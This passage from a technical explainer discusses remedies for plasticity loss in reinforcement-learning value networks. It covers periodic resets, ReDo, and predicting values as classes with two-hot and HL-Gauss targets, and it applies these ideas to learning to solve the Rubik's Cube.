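Another remedy is to replace damaged weights with new random ones. According to Sokar and colleagues, a method that Nikishin and colleagues proposed in 2022 resets the last layers of the network at regular intervals and keeps all the stored data. Nikishin and colleagues thought that networks adapt too closely to their earliest experience when training makes many updates per move. After a reset, the network learns again from the whole store, which takes many updates and is difficult in tasks with too much experience to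 store.

In a comparison on 17 Atari games with one update per move, periodic resets and a weight penalty did about equally well, and ReDo did better than both. On two simulated control tasks, only ReDo avoided a drop in performance. ReDo resets only dormant units, so it keeps more of what the network has learned.

Full resets would suit the Rubik's Cube better than most tasks, because scrambling produces unlimited training cubes and nothing depends on stored experience. A delayed copy could keep supplying targets while a new network learns them. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues ran a control experiment this way, restarting the network before each round, and the rank still fell from one round to the next. Resets remove damage from the weights, but they don't restore any detail that earlier fits had lost from the targets.

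### Predicting the value as a class

A value network usually outputs one number and trains with squared error. It can instead output a probability for each of a set of bins, where each bin stands for a value, and train with cross-entropy like an image classifier. Its estimate is then the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities.

The two-hot method turns a target into probabilities by dividing it between the two nearest bins. If the bins are whole numbers of moves, a target of 4.4 gives 0.6 to bin 4 and 0.4 to bin 5, so the weighted average is 4.4. Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, favour a smoother method, HL-Gauss, which spreads the target over nearby bins using a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.75 bins, the same target gives about 11% to bin 3, 44% to bin 4, 38% to bin 5 and 7% to bin 6. A small change in the target therefore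 changes these probabilities only slightly, and when the target is 4.4, a prediction of 5 is penalised less than a prediction of 10.

This keeps the gradient on each output at or below 1, as with ADI's policy output, so a sudden jump in the targets can't produce an enormous error signal. It also keeps the estimate within the range of the bins. In a run that would otherwise diverge, the values can still rise to the highest bin and stay there, because the bins don't remove the cause of the divergence.

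Classification also avoids the problem caused by large constants in the targets. Lyle and colleagues tested this with a DQN that is given an image and receives a reward of 1 for naming its class. At γ = 0.99, the ordinary network lost plasticity even with layer normalisation, while predicting two-hot classes appeared to solve the problem completely. At γ = 0, where large values play no part, the classification network did lose plasticity. Its probabilities had become almost exactly 0 or 1, so new labels caused a sharp jump in the error. Giving every class a small probability in the labels fixed this. HL-Gauss also avoids labels of exactly 1, though it spreads the probability only over nearby bins.

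Farebrother and colleagues replaced squared error with classification in existing methods. This improved results on Atari, robot manipulation, chess without search and a word game, and it helped most with large networks. They attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and moving targets. The earlier comparison by Lyle and colleagues also supports using classification. Among the changes they tested, normalisation layers and outputs divided into classes preserved plasticity best.

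Later designs tend to combine these remedies. XQC, from 2025, uses batch normalisation, weight normalisation and classification, on the argument that together they make the error surface much easier for gradient descent to follow. The Rubik's Cube would be a natural test for classification, because the number of moves needed to solve it is always a whole number from 0 to 26. The bins would keep estimates within that range, but they wouldn't fix the solved cube's value at 0, so training would still need that boundary condition.
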